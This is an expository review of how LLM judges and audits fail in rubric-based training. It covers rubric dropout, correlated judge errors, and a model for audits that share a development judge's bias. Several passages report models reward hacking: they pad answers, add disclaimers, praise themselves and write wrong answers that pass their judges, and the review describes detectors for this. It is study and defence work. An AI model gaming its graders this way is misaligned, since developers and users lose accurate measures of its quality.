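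Developers who can't afford a stronger judge need another way to tell when to stop. Mahmoud and colleagues propose one that uses only the model in training. They put the rubric in its prompt, sample ten answers to each question, and then calculate how probable the same model finds those answers without the rubric. The *self-internalization gap* is the average difference per token in log-probability:

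Δ = average of (log-probability without the rubric − log-probability with it)

The gap is normally negative. It moves towards zero as the model learns to write the kind of answer it would write if it could see the rubric. In all four runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. Under the weak judges, the gap stopped improving midway, while the training score still looked good. But the gap compares the model's answers with its own attempt to follow the rubric, so it can't show that the rubric leaves something out.

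### Dropping criteria at random

Yang and colleagues test a remedy that leaves out a random part of each rubric at every training step, so a shortcut that satisfies one criterion no longer earns a reward at every step. The judge scores all the answers to a question with the same shortened rubric, which keeps their scores comparable. Evaluation uses the full rubric.

A small example shows why this might help. Suppose two answers each lead their group by 4 points under the full rubric. One is narrow and gets its lead from a single criterion with weight 4. The other is broad and gets its lead from four criteria with weight 1 each. If each criterion independently has an even chance of dropping out, both leads average 2 points, but the standard deviation is 2 points for the narrow answer and 1 for the broad one. The narrow answer's reward is noisier, which should slow down learning from it. Yang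 and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

For their largest model (8 billion parameters), dropping about half the criteria raised the average score that the stronger judge gave late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% on the hard part of HealthBench, and from 50.4% to 57.4% on ResearchQA. Peak scores hardly changed, so the method mainly slows the decline. On ResearchQA, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points when no criteria were dropped. Dropping 60% of the criteria, which the team tried only in medicine, did slightly worse than dropping none.

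Almost all these figures come from single training runs. One exception is a 4-billion-parameter model that the team trained twice on medical questions with half the criteria missing. Late in training, those two runs scored 26.2% and 23.1%, while the run without dropout scored 23.2%. Gains of two or three points could therefore be chance, though the seven-point gain on ResearchQA is harder to attribute to chance.

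Rubrics often contain near-duplicates, which weaken the method because a trick still raises the score if one copy remains. If each of three copies has an even chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore also grouped similar criteria and kept or dropped each group as a whole. This added another 0.8 to 2.8 points, though these results again come mostly from single runs.

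### Answers that meet the rubric and get worse

Dropout can't add a criterion that the rubric never contained. To see what missing criteria do, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model's answers to 500 questions with those of the medical model they had trained with the strong judge. The three panel models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged without it.

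The panel's average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show where the trained model lost:

| Dimension | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The judges without the rubric were still instructed to rate conciseness and relevance, count false claims, and put a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. These instructions worked against the trained model, whose answers were nearly three times as long as the original model's. Each of the three judges separately found the same pattern of one gain and several losses, but different instructions might have produced a smaller margin than 78.4%.

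The rubrics suggest an explanation. A language model classified 12,956 criteria, and by its classification 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a kind of formatting, while 8.6% rewarded being correct or avoiding a fault. During training, the share of presence criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, and the share for correctness and avoiding faults fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was for safety disclaimers, which a model can add without knowing anything more about medicine. The share of those criteria met rose from 26% to 60%.

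A rubric gets this way because an expert can list the facts that a good answer should contain, but nobody can list every way an answer might be misleading, bloated or subtly false. The formula allows negative weights, but every criterion in these training sets had a positive one.

Longer answers also give a model more chances to be wrong. When Mahmoud and colleagues followed the same questions through training, answers that met more presence criteria contained more false claims, though the share of claims that were false was no higher. That would still be a worse report for a purchasing manager, because twice as many claims at the same error rate means twice as many false statements to act on.

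This evidence is correlational. The researchers did not change the weights and retrain, so they can't say how much of the damage the missing penalties caused. The science model trained with the strong judge did much better and came close to matching its original, though it still won only 37.6% of comparisons without the rubric. On HealthBench questions, where rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to correctness and avoiding faults, the medical model's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points, compared with 1.02 on the others. That fits the explanation, but the questions also differed. Each of the four configurations had only one training run, and models did all the judging.

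Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for missing criteria before training starts. In their simplest example, a rubric checks only whether the answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also puts Paris in Asia gets full marks. To find such gaps, a language model writes answers that satisfy the rubric but fail the task. The same model, in separate roles, confirms the defect, revises the rubric and checks that the revision keeps the other valid criteria. A second model, used only for grading, checks that the bad answer now loses marks. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds.

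The revised rubrics picked the better answer in 77.1% of pairs where one answer was known to be better, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt and 74.0% for the best competing method. But the system can repair only the defects that the first model detects, so it might never suggest asking about the supplier's only factory if that model misses the omission.

### How well judges grade research reports

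Research reports are harder to judge than these answers because they are longer and the evidence for their claims is in other documents. *Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested judges by planting errors in reports. A language model edited only one passage of a report to introduce a specific fault, such as missing evidence. Two people checked every pair of original and edited reports. A judge then scored the two reports separately, and passed if it gave the original a higher score.

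The best of 14 judges scored the undamaged report above the damaged one in 47.5% of the 200 pairs. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong judge in the Scale AI experiments, did so in 46.5%, and GPT-5.4, a member of the panel, in 38.0%. In most pairs, then, each of these judges either gave both reports the same score or preferred the damaged one. Because ties count as failures, rates below 50% do not mean that the judges did worse than guessing. Newer models have since replaced several of these judges, and planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones.

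Judges did better when they saw one passage at a time. With a rubric, GPT-5.4 rose from 38.0% to 55.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 32.5% to 56.9%. Faults that are obvious in a single passage may not show up in the score for a whole report. Other faults, such as drifting off topic, were easier to detect in the full text, so a developer needs both kinds of check. Accuracy fell when the judge had to pick the original from a group with four to seven damaged versions, which is the kind of choice a system relies on when it writes ten drafts and submits the one the judge picks.

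Superficial features influence judges too. In *ReportLogic*, Zhao, Huan and colleagues (2026) had three experts compare pairs of reports on the quality of their argument, then asked 16 language models to do the same. Judges often favour a text because of its position in the pair, so a verdict counted only if it stayed the same when the reports swapped places. The models agreed with the experts between 34% and 74% of the time, depending on the model and the source of the questions. GPT-4.1 agreed 71% of the time on questions from one website and 34% on questions from another.

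Zhao and colleagues then changed the presentation of 300 reports while keeping the argument the same. In general, making a report longer was the most effective way to win a judge's preference. More visible structure and the appearance of evidence helped somewhat, and cautious wording helped least. Some judges were much less affected than others. Zhao and colleagues also mention that models are known to tend to favour their own writing.

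More reasoning did not reliably help. OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, was unusually likely to prefer reports in which the researchers had damaged the link between evidence and conclusion. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such models work out the missing step themselves and then overlook that the report omits it. This resembles the medical and science experiments, where judges wrongly gave credit for content that was not stated. A purchasing manager without the judge's background knowledge may not be able to work out the missing step.

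A smaller judge that the team trained for this task agreed with the experts 73% to 75% of the time, and presentation influenced its verdicts less. It was trained on cases where three frontier models had reached the same verdict, so it may have inherited any mistakes they share. All the judges agreed more closely with the experts when they used rubrics written for the specific question.

How a developer poses the question can matter as much as the choice of model. In *LiveResearchBench*, Wang, Ming and colleagues first asked a judge to grade research reports from 1 to 5, and its grades matched human judgement less than half the time. They then gave the judge narrower tasks. It used checklists to assess presentation and completeness, searched for inconsistencies and uncited claims, and compared reports with a reference report to assess depth of analysis. With two models as judges, agreement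 with people ranged from 82% for consistency to 100% for completeness. *DRBench Pro* (2026) also found that simpler questions helped, as yes-or-no verdicts matched human-reviewed labels better than three-level ones for all three judges it compared.

LLM judges do particularly well when they only have to find whether something is present. In *DRBench* (2025), a judge and human evaluators agreed in more than 91% of 264 cases on whether an insight from a report appeared on a reference list. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) reports that five people called 97.5% of a judge's scores and explanations reasonable, although accepting an explanation is easier than reaching the same verdict without seeing it. Analysis is harder to grade. In *Autorubric* (2026), judges disagreed on 28% of the criteria about critical analysis, about twice the rate for criteria on listing items or on depth. The gap between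 the top two research systems was statistically significant under one judge but not under another.

A developer who rewrites a rubric as a list of things to find makes the judge more reliable, but also creates more presence criteria, which a system can satisfy by adding text. To check whether length and the appearance of evidence account for some of the judge's 28 preferences, the pump maker could have an analyst put one serious error into each of the newer reports, then count how often the judge still prefers them.

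## How much does a passed audit add to a high score?

A passed audit adds less to a high score the more it shares the score's errors. In the pump maker's audit, an LLM judge picked the newer report in 28 of 40 pairs. A judge choosing at random would have less than a 1% chance of picking it that often. A better explanation than luck is that the judge favors long, heavily cited text, which 40 rounds of tuning for coverage probably produced.

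### When the score and the audit share a bias

Chen and colleagues, whose null loop isolates the effect of luck, deal with shared errors in a second result. They split the score that guides development into three parts:

development score = *u* + *b* + ε

Here *u* is the true quality of one version of the system, *b* is the development judge's systematic bias in that version's favour, and ε is random noise. An audit gives the same version the score

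audit score = *u* + λ*b* + ξ

The coefficient λ (lambda) is the fraction of the bias that carries over to the audit, and ξ is the rest of the audit's error. If the audit's errors are unrelated to the development judge's, λ is 0. If the firm reruns the same judge in the same way, λ is 1.

The audited gain is the final version's audit score minus the initial version's. If ξ averages zero for every version that development could have selected, the expected audited gain is the true gain plus an error of λ times the growth in *b*.

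Suppose the reports truly improve by 2 points while the bias in their favour grows by 10. Without noise, the development score rises by 12. The audit score rises by 2 if λ is 0, by 7 if λ is 0.5, and by 12 if λ is 1.

A bias that both judges share matters only if it grows from one version to the next. If both judges give every version 10 points too many, the excess cancels when the firm compares two versions. A shared bias also does no damage if development never exploits it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of unreliable graders in reinforcement learning, describes an experiment in which researchers planted eight biases in a judge. Training exploited six of them, each after 68 to 478 steps, but never exploited the other two.

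If development does find the bias, the error can grow with every round. Chen and colleagues show that when each accepted change raises the bias *b* by at least δ and none lowers it, the audit overstates the true gain by at least λδ times the expected number of accepted changes. With a λ of 0.5 and eight accepted changes that each add at least one point of bias, the audit overstates the gain by at least four points.

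The formula works only if both scores are on the same scale, or on scales that a linear conversion can match. The pump maker's coverage percentage and its judge's 28 wins don't meet that condition, so the firm can't use them in the formula. It would need the same kind of mark from both graders on both versions.

### What the two gains leave open

Suppose the firm had such marks, with a gain of 12 on the development score and 7 on the audit. Any of these histories would produce them:

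| True gain | Growth in bias | λ | Development gain | Audited gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | 0 | 12 | 7 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.5 | 12 | 7 |
| 0 | 12 | 0.58 | 12 | 7 |
| −8 | 20 | 0.75 | 12 | 7 |

In the last row, the reports got much worse while both measures rose. Two measurements can't determine three unknowns, and collecting more data on the same two measures would only make the 12 and the 7 more precise.

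The firm needs a third measurement whose errors are unrelated to the bias. Chen and colleagues suggest a program that tests the claimed property directly, a panel of experts whose level of agreement is known, or a fixed set of labelled examples. If such a reference shows a true gain of 2, then λ is (7 − 2)/(12 − 2), or 0.5. But if the reference carries a fifth of the same bias, it shows a gain of 4, and the estimate of λ falls to 0.375. The firm would then overestimate both the quality of the reports and the independence of the audit.

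An easier test uses a change whose true value the firm already knows. An analyst could pad some of the old reports with irrelevant citations, which can't improve them. If the padding raises the development judge's mark by 6 points and the audit's by 3, the audit shares about half of the judge's bias towards citations. Judges have other biases too, each with its own λ, and development determines which of them grow. Chen and colleagues therefore want developers to compare a judge with the reference on outputs produced after optimisation. Good agreement on ordinary reports from before the tuning is weak evidence of agreement on the reports that the tuning selected.

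### Two passes as evidence

Readers of an announcement rarely see gains on a common scale. They learn that the system passed two checks and have to decide how much more confident that should make them.

Suppose each check passes a better system with probability 0.9 and a no-better one with probability 0.4, and that the reader starts with even odds. One pass multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.4, or 2.25, which gives 69% confidence that the system is better. What a second pass adds depends on its relationship to the first:

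| How the two checks are related | Odds after two passes | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Errors are independent | 5.06 to 1 | 84% |
| The second copies the first half the time | 3.05 to 1 | 75% |
| The second always copies the first | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| Both pass every system | 1 to 1 | 50% |

In the third row the audit adds nothing, because anyone who knew the first result already knew the second. The last row describes a developer who has optimised against both checks until the system passes whether or not it is better. *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*, a formal study of how people should combine reports from imperfect sources, covers the same case. A source that is equally likely to give a positive report whether a claim is true or false does not change confidence in the claim.

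Most real cases fall in between. If optimisation raises the chance of passing each check from 0.4 to 0.8 for a system that is no better, two independent passes leave the reader only 56% confident that the system is better. The checks haven't changed, so a validation study on ordinary reports would still find the pass rate of 0.4.

A failed audit carries more information than a passed one under these assumptions. A better system fails with probability 0.1 and one that is no better fails with probability 0.6, so a failure divides the odds by 6. After one pass and one failure, confidence that the system is better drops to 27%. This figure stays the same even if the second check has a 50% chance of copying the first, because different results show that it wasn't a copy. The formula with λ similarly implies that the reports have probably got worse if the audit finds no gain even though the bias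 has grown and the audit shares some of it.

### Fresh tasks and other companies' models

People usually make an audit independent by running it on new tasks and using a judge from a different company. New tasks guard against luck and make it more plausible that ξ averages zero, but they don't change λ.

Changing the company helps, though how much is an empirical matter. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a small model write answers to school arithmetic problems, judge them without seeing the answer key, and train on its own verdicts. In one round of this, the judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed near 20%. Zhou then gave the wrong answers to judges that had played no part in the training. Because an answer key exists, it is possible to work out a rough λ for each judge, by dividing the growth in the wrong answers it accepted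 by the growth for the training judge:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | After | Rough λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the training judge | 65% | 91% | 1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% | 0.77 |
| Gemma-3-12B (Google) | 76% | 92% | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (Meta) | 48% | 57% | 0.35 |
| All three families must accept | 44% | 55% | 0.45 |

The two judges from other companies shared less of the bias than the larger models from the same family, but neither was close to free of it. Requiring three judges to agree barely helped. At the end, the three together accepted 55% of the wrong answers, while Llama alone accepted 57%.

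Zhou explains the weakness of the trio by supposing that all the judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. In this example, half of the wrong answers look plausible, and each judge accepts 80% of those and 20% of the rest, which is half of all wrong answers. If the judges' errors were independent, all three would accept a wrong answer 12.5% of the time. Because they all respond to plausibility, they do so 26% of the time. Once training has made every wrong answer look plausible, this rises to 51%.

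These results come from small models, and Zhou stopped the model that wrote the answers from reasoning step by step, which kept its accuracy low and left many wrong answers that could be made to look right. With normal reasoning, the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true accuracy was 9 to 13 points, compared with 74 without it. A system that is mostly right has less room to mislead its judge. The firm doesn't know how often its report-writing system reaches wrong conclusions, so it can't tell whether this applies to that system.

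Averaging over many judges has a similar limit. *CyclicJudge* (2026) models each judge as adding a fixed offset to every score and shows how to rotate judges so that the offsets cancel. It measures the offsets relative to the pool's average, so they average zero by definition. Rotation removes the differences between judges but leaves in any error they all share, and that error looks like quality. Judges tend to err in the same direction. Mahmoud and colleagues tested five candidate judges against their panel, and in both medicine and science all five gave undeserved credit more often than they withheld deserved credit.

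How a developer uses a judge can matter more than which company made it, as it did in Zhou's tests. When Zhou told the judge to recompute the answer while looking at the one it was grading, it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. When it had to give its own answer first, it accepted 1.2%. Reports have no single correct answer, but a judge could read the documents and list a supplier's main risks before it sees the report. The report would then be less likely to sway the judge, although the judge would still miss any risk it had left off its list.

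### Can a fixed bias make two judges drift apart?

*Rubric Dropout* rules out constant generosity as the reason its two judges' scores diverged. That is correct if a judge adds a constant number of points, which cancels out of every gain. But a judge's generosity can be constant in other ways, and some of them produce a widening gap.

Suppose a judge adds one point for every 500 words. If the reports grow from 2,000 words to 6,000, the unearned points grow from 4 to 12, even though the rule hasn't changed. Zhou similarly found that a judge frozen as it was before training accepted a larger share of wrong answers as the model's answers changed. The share was 65% at the start and 89% after one round, when there were almost as many wrong answers as before. For a model twice the size, it rose from 44% to 93%.

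A judge can even have constant error rates and still drift away from the truth. Zhou's formula for the gap is

pass rate − accuracy = (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate − accuracy × false-negative rate

If a judge always accepts 40% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, a fall in accuracy from 60% to 40% lowers the pass rate from 70% to 60%, so the gap between pass rate and accuracy doubles from 10 points to 20. The pass rate still moves in the same direction as accuracy, as it must for any judge with constant error rates that accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. A gap can also widen harmlessly when two judges use different scales. If one judge's marks are twice as spread out as another's, a real improvement will widen the gap between their marks.

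The direction of the two curves is therefore more informative than the distance between them. When one score rises while the other falls, as in *Rubric Dropout*, at least one judge's errors must have changed with the text. Constant offsets, constant error rates and mismatched scales cannot fully explain opposite movements.

When the development and audited scores rise together, the result is harder to interpret. In the model of Chen and colleagues, the gap between the development gain and the audited gain is (1 − λ) times the growth in the bias. If the bias grows by 10 points and λ is 0.9, the two gains differ by only 1 point, but the audit overstates the improvement by 9. If λ is 1, there is no gap, however large the bias becomes.

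Something like this happened when Mahmoud and colleagues trained a medical model with their strong judge. The judge's scores and the panel's tracked each other closely, but both relied on the same incomplete rubric, and the damage showed only when the panel judged without the rubric. *Checking the Checkers* describes another experiment, in which a model trained with judges that reason before they answer produced outputs that also fooled a separate "gold" judge meant to represent true quality.

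### Agreement that comes from the method

In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell, whose law appears earlier, and Donald Fiske addressed a version of this problem. They proposed a way to tell whether two measurements agree because they measure the same thing or because they use the same method. The researcher measures several traits, each by several methods. Measures of the same trait by different methods should agree, and more closely than measures of different traits by the same method.

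The pump maker could try this with accuracy and clarity. The LLM judge marks each report on both. An analyst also checks accuracy against the source documents, and the firm measures clarity by timing how long purchasing managers take to find the answer they need. If the judge's accuracy marks correlate at 0.8 with its clarity marks but only at 0.3 with the analyst's findings, the accuracy marks mostly reflect the judge's general impression of the report.

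*Coordinates of Capability* (2026) applies the approach to the evaluation of language models. Its Judge Bias Score measures how often a judge changes its verdict after edits that don't change the meaning. For an audit, the firm would also want to know whether the same edits sway both judges, because two judges that each change 10% of their verdicts might share all of their errors or almost none.

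Philosophers use the term "variety-of-evidence thesis" for the claim that agreement between different instruments is worth more than repeated agreement from one. The thesis seems obvious, but it has exceptions. Hartmann and Bovens (2001) showed that a hypothesis sometimes gets more support from one instrument than from several independent ones. *Bayesian networks and the problem of unreliable instruments* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2002) compares several ways of gathering support from instruments that may not work, including repeated measurement and calibration.

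A simplified version of their model shows how. Suppose a judge has a 20% chance of being reliable. A reliable judge is always right, while an unreliable one ignores the reports and passes systems at random 20% of the time, with a fresh draw each time. Starting from even odds, one pass from each of two such judges gives 84% confidence that the system is better. Two passes from a single judge give 88%. An unreliable judge would pass the system twice only 4% of the time, so the second pass is also evidence that the judge is reliable, which makes the first pass more credible.

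The exception assumes that unreliable instruments give results at random. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objects to this assumption and shows that the thesis holds again if unreliable sources are systematically biased instead. In the example, suppose an unreliable judge has a 20% chance of passing everything and otherwise passes nothing. Two passes from one judge then give only a 69% probability that the report is good, the same as a single pass, while passes from two separate judges still give 84%.

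An LLM judge's marks vary from run to run, and they are also consistently biased. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) uses a model closer to this, in which reliable instruments make random errors and biased ones lean in one direction without being completely predictable. It also includes Claveau's model among those in which the thesis can fail, so independence isn't guaranteed to help even in that model. The pump maker can reduce noise by running the same judge ten times, but that won't reveal whether the judge favors long reports.

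Jonah Schupbach, a philosopher who works on robustness, offers a more practical criterion: a new check is valuable when it could rule out a rival explanation that the earlier checks did not. A judge from another company could rule out the explanation that the first judge favours its own company's style. It would do little to rule out the explanation that judges in general like length. To test that explanation, the firm could cut the new reports to the length of the old ones and give them to the same judge again.

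### When an audit starts to guide choices

Even an audit with a λ of 0 can lose its value once its results guide development. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives an example using data with 10,000 random attributes and labels assigned by coin toss, so no method could predict the labels more than 50% of the time. The data were split into a training set and a holdout set of 10,000 cases each. A simulated analyst picked 500 attributes that correlated with the labels in the training set, then kept only those whose correlation in the holdout set had the same sign and was also large enough. The resulting classifier appeared to be more than 63% accurate on both sets, so the score and the audit were both wrong, although neither had a biased grader.

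Their remedy, Thresholdout, puts a program between the analyst and the holdout set. When a result on the training set is close to the holdout result, the program returns the training result, so the analyst learns only that the two are close. When they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout result with random noise added. In the experiment, this kept the analyst from overfitting to the holdout set. The guarantee covers a very large number of questions, as long as only a limited number reveal overfitting.

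A simpler argument in the same paper suggests that smaller firms can consult an auditor more often if the auditor reveals less. If an audit's past answers could have formed *N* different histories, a misleading result that has probability β on a fresh audit has probability at most *N*β on the reused one. Ten pass-or-fail answers have 1,024 possible histories. If a version that is no better has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing a fresh audit by luck, the bound is above 100% and guarantees nothing. But if the auditor stops answering after the second failure, only 11 histories allow another try, and the bound is 1.1%.

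The pump maker has 40 suppliers, too few to benefit from Thresholdout. Even when a holdout set of that size is used only once, the standard bound that Dwork and colleagues rely on guarantees only that the chance of an error of ten points or more is at most 90%. The real risk is lower, but the firm would do better to set aside some suppliers for each new audit.

Developers often don't keep the tasks they use for selection separate from those they use for evaluation. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies of AI systems that their creators describe as recursively self-improving. They found that 60% evaluated the result on tasks that had not been used for any selection, while 14 of the others had also used the evaluation tasks for some choices, such as which version to report. A language model did much of the classification. In a random sample that people also classified, only 45% had properly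 separate tasks.

Reusing the holdout set has often done less damage than the theory allows, as the ImageNet and Kaggle studies mentioned earlier found. The theory has to cover an analyst who extracts as much as possible from the holdout set, like the one who tested thousands of attributes on it. Developers who look only at an overall score learn much less. Among the studies that Chen and colleagues review, one found that 9 of 11 skills chosen on validation tasks also improved performance on a separate test. But when researchers in another study re-evaluated 23 of their best candidates, the first score had been higher than the average of the later ones in 19 cases.

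The reassuring results from ImageNet and Kaggle also concern benchmarks that mark predictions against fixed answers. They suggest that a firm can reuse its 40 suppliers a few times without much harm, but not that it can safely reuse a judge. Thresholdout doesn't make reusing a judge safe either, because it keeps the judge's average mark on the holdout tasks close to its average on all such tasks, and that average includes whatever marks the judge gives for padding.

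## Where have a measure and its audit failed together, and what exposed it?

### A judge that rewards self-praise

Developers rarely know a judge's biases in advance, so they find it hard to tell when training has started to exploit one. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by planting a bias themselves. Their training environment, CHERRL, combines two judges. One marks each answer against an ordinary rubric. The other looks for a single feature and adds a bonus when it finds it:

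training score = rubric score + 0.5 × *b*

Here *b* is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise. The team tried four features: particular words, blessing phrases, a fixed layout, and praise of the answer itself. For each feature, they trained Qwen3-4B, a small model with public weights, once on VerInstruct (a set of instruction-following tasks) and once on HealthBench. These are the eight runs mentioned earlier, and in six of them the model learned to earn the bonus.

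They then tested the VerInstruct models on three benchmarks. IFBench uses programs to check whether an answer follows the instructions. Arena-Hard uses an LLM to compare pairs of answers, and WritingBench uses one to score pieces of writing.

| Model | IFBench | Arena-Hard | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.7 | 10.3 | 4.5 |
| Trained with no planted bias | 33.3 | 8.5 | 4.4 |
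| Trained with the self-praise bonus | 23.7 | 10.5 | 3.9 |
| Trained with the word bonus | 27.3 | 9.5 | 3.9 |
| Trained with the layout bonus | 27.3 | 7.0 | 4.0 |

The self-praise bonus lowered the model's score by eight points on IFBench, where a program that ignores tone does the grading, but its Arena-Hard score stayed where it was. A developer who audited with Arena-Hard alone would have preferred this model to the one trained with no planted bias. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge gives higher scores for the same habits that the bonus rewarded, though they didn't test this.

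The WritingBench score did fall, from 4.5 to 3.9, so a language model's marks can reflect this kind of harm. Arena-Hard also detected some of it, with scores falling to 7.0 for the model with the layout bonus and from 10.3 to 8.5 for a self-praising model trained on HealthBench. An audit may therefore miss one bias and detect another, so a developer who doesn't know which bias the model learned to exploit can't tell which audit to trust.

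The six successful runs also suggest which biases a model learns to exploit first. During the first 60 steps, the researchers compared the odds of a feature appearing in good answers and in bad ones. Blessing phrases in medical answers were about equally common in both (an odds ratio of 1.02), and the model began to exploit them at step 68. Self-praise on VerInstruct was rarer in good answers (0.53), and exploitation began only at step 478. The other four runs roughly fit the same pattern. If this holds more widely, systems will learn soonest to fake the features that accompany good work, which could well include citations in a supplier-risk report.

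Wang and colleagues also built a detector that uses the model's outputs and training scores but has no information about the bonus. It compares early outputs with late ones to find habits that have spread. Its best version found the start of the exploitation in all six runs, with an average error of 20 steps. Two simpler monitors that examined each step in isolation missed three of the six, because a single self-praising answer looks unremarkable and the exploitation shows only in the change over time.

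### Wrong answers that other judges also accept

The CHERRL researchers planted the bias themselves, so they knew what it was. Zhou's self-play experiment had no planted bias, but the model learned to write wrong answers that its own judge accepted, and judge models from Google and Meta accepted many of them too. Chen and colleagues cite this as a case where λ is above zero across model families.

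Zhou exposed the failure by counting correct final answers against an answer key that was kept out of the prompts and rewards. A separate control run used the same training procedure but rewarded answers that matched the key instead of answers the judge passed. In that run, accuracy rose by three points and the gap between the judge's pass rate and accuracy no longer widened, so the inflation came from rewarding the judge's verdict and not from the training method.

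A developer who learns that an audit missed something might add the auditor to the signal used in development. Zhou tried this by rewarding only answers that judges from all three families accepted. True accuracy did not change, but the share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%. A larger judge that took no part in the training also accepted 85% of the wrong answers, up from 56%.

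Selection without any training produced a similar gap. A small model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems, and the same model judged which to submit. With one program per problem, the share the judge passed was 20 points higher than the share that passed hidden tests. With 16 to choose from, the gap grew to 59 points, while the share of chosen programs that passed hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%. Writing ten drafts of a report and submitting the one a judge rates highest is the same procedure.

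When Zhou repeated the self-play with a Google model, only three of five runs inflated the judge's pass rate. In all of these tasks, a program could check the answers and reveal the gap, but it can't do that for a report's overall conclusion.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Judges from different companies might accept the same errors because their models make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company were more likely to make the same errors, but so were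 accurate models from different companies.

Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking other models. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the one that supplied the key, because a wrong answer counted as correct whenever both models had made the same mistake. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because their right answers counted as wrong wherever the key was wrong.

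In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine language models judge free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, passed 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. Among 130 models, the more capable ones also made mistakes that were more alike.

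Two studies from 2026 convert such correlations into a number of independent judges. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of ρ, the effective number is

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Ten judges count as ten if they are uncorrelated, but as only one if they are perfectly correlated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked judges which of two answers was better.

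| Panel | Judges | Average ρ | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: seven model families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five small open-weight models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues: six frontier models | 6 | 0.44 | 1.9 |
| Hossain and colleagues: six frontier and five open-weight models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

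The effective number describes how much averaging reduces random error. It doesn't predict how often the majority is right, which Kohli measured separately. The panel of nine was right 72.0% of the time, barely above its best member at 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9% of items.

Some of the correlation may come from mistakes in the answer keys. If a label is wrong, every judge that gives the right answer is counted as making the same error, which inflates the correlation most for the most accurate judges. If three judges each made independent errors on 4% of pairs, and 4% of the key's labels were wrong, the judges would score about 92%, close to what the three frontier models achieved. Their measured error correlation would be 0.46, even though their real errors were independent. Their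 correlation with a judge that is right 65% of the time would be 0.08. Hossain and colleagues measured 0.07 between frontier and open-weight judges, so wrong labels could account for much of the pattern they found. They tested random label errors, which barely changed ρ, but only on the panel of small models, where wrong labels matter less.

Kohli's result is harder to explain this way, because each label rests on the votes of 100 people. The correct answers in Zhou's experiment are whole numbers, which leaves little room for dispute. Judges therefore do share errors, but the figure of 1.4 for the newest models may be too pessimistic.

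Adding weaker judges to the six frontier models doubled the effective number to 3.8, but variety helps only if the extra judges are good enough. The majority of the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models from different companies.

Developers can also mistake repeated votes on the same reports for independent evidence. If ten judges each compare reports on 40 suppliers, the pump maker has 400 votes but only 40 suppliers. Hossain and colleagues drew repeated samples of 100 pairs from one part of their data and tested each sample twice, first counting every vote separately and then counting pairs. In 28% of the samples, only the first test produced a statistically significant winner.

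None of these studies used long reports, and they measured errors on fixed sets of texts, before any optimisation against the judges.

### Situation reports that look complete

*Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (Kumar, 2026) examines disaster reporting, which is closer to professional work. It compares 121 situation reports and related products from humanitarian organisations with 261 drafted by two DeepSeek language models. The reports covered Cyclone Idai, hurricanes Irma and Maria, an earthquake in Puebla and floods in Kerala. The models wrote each draft from a sample of up to 400 Twitter posts from a single day.

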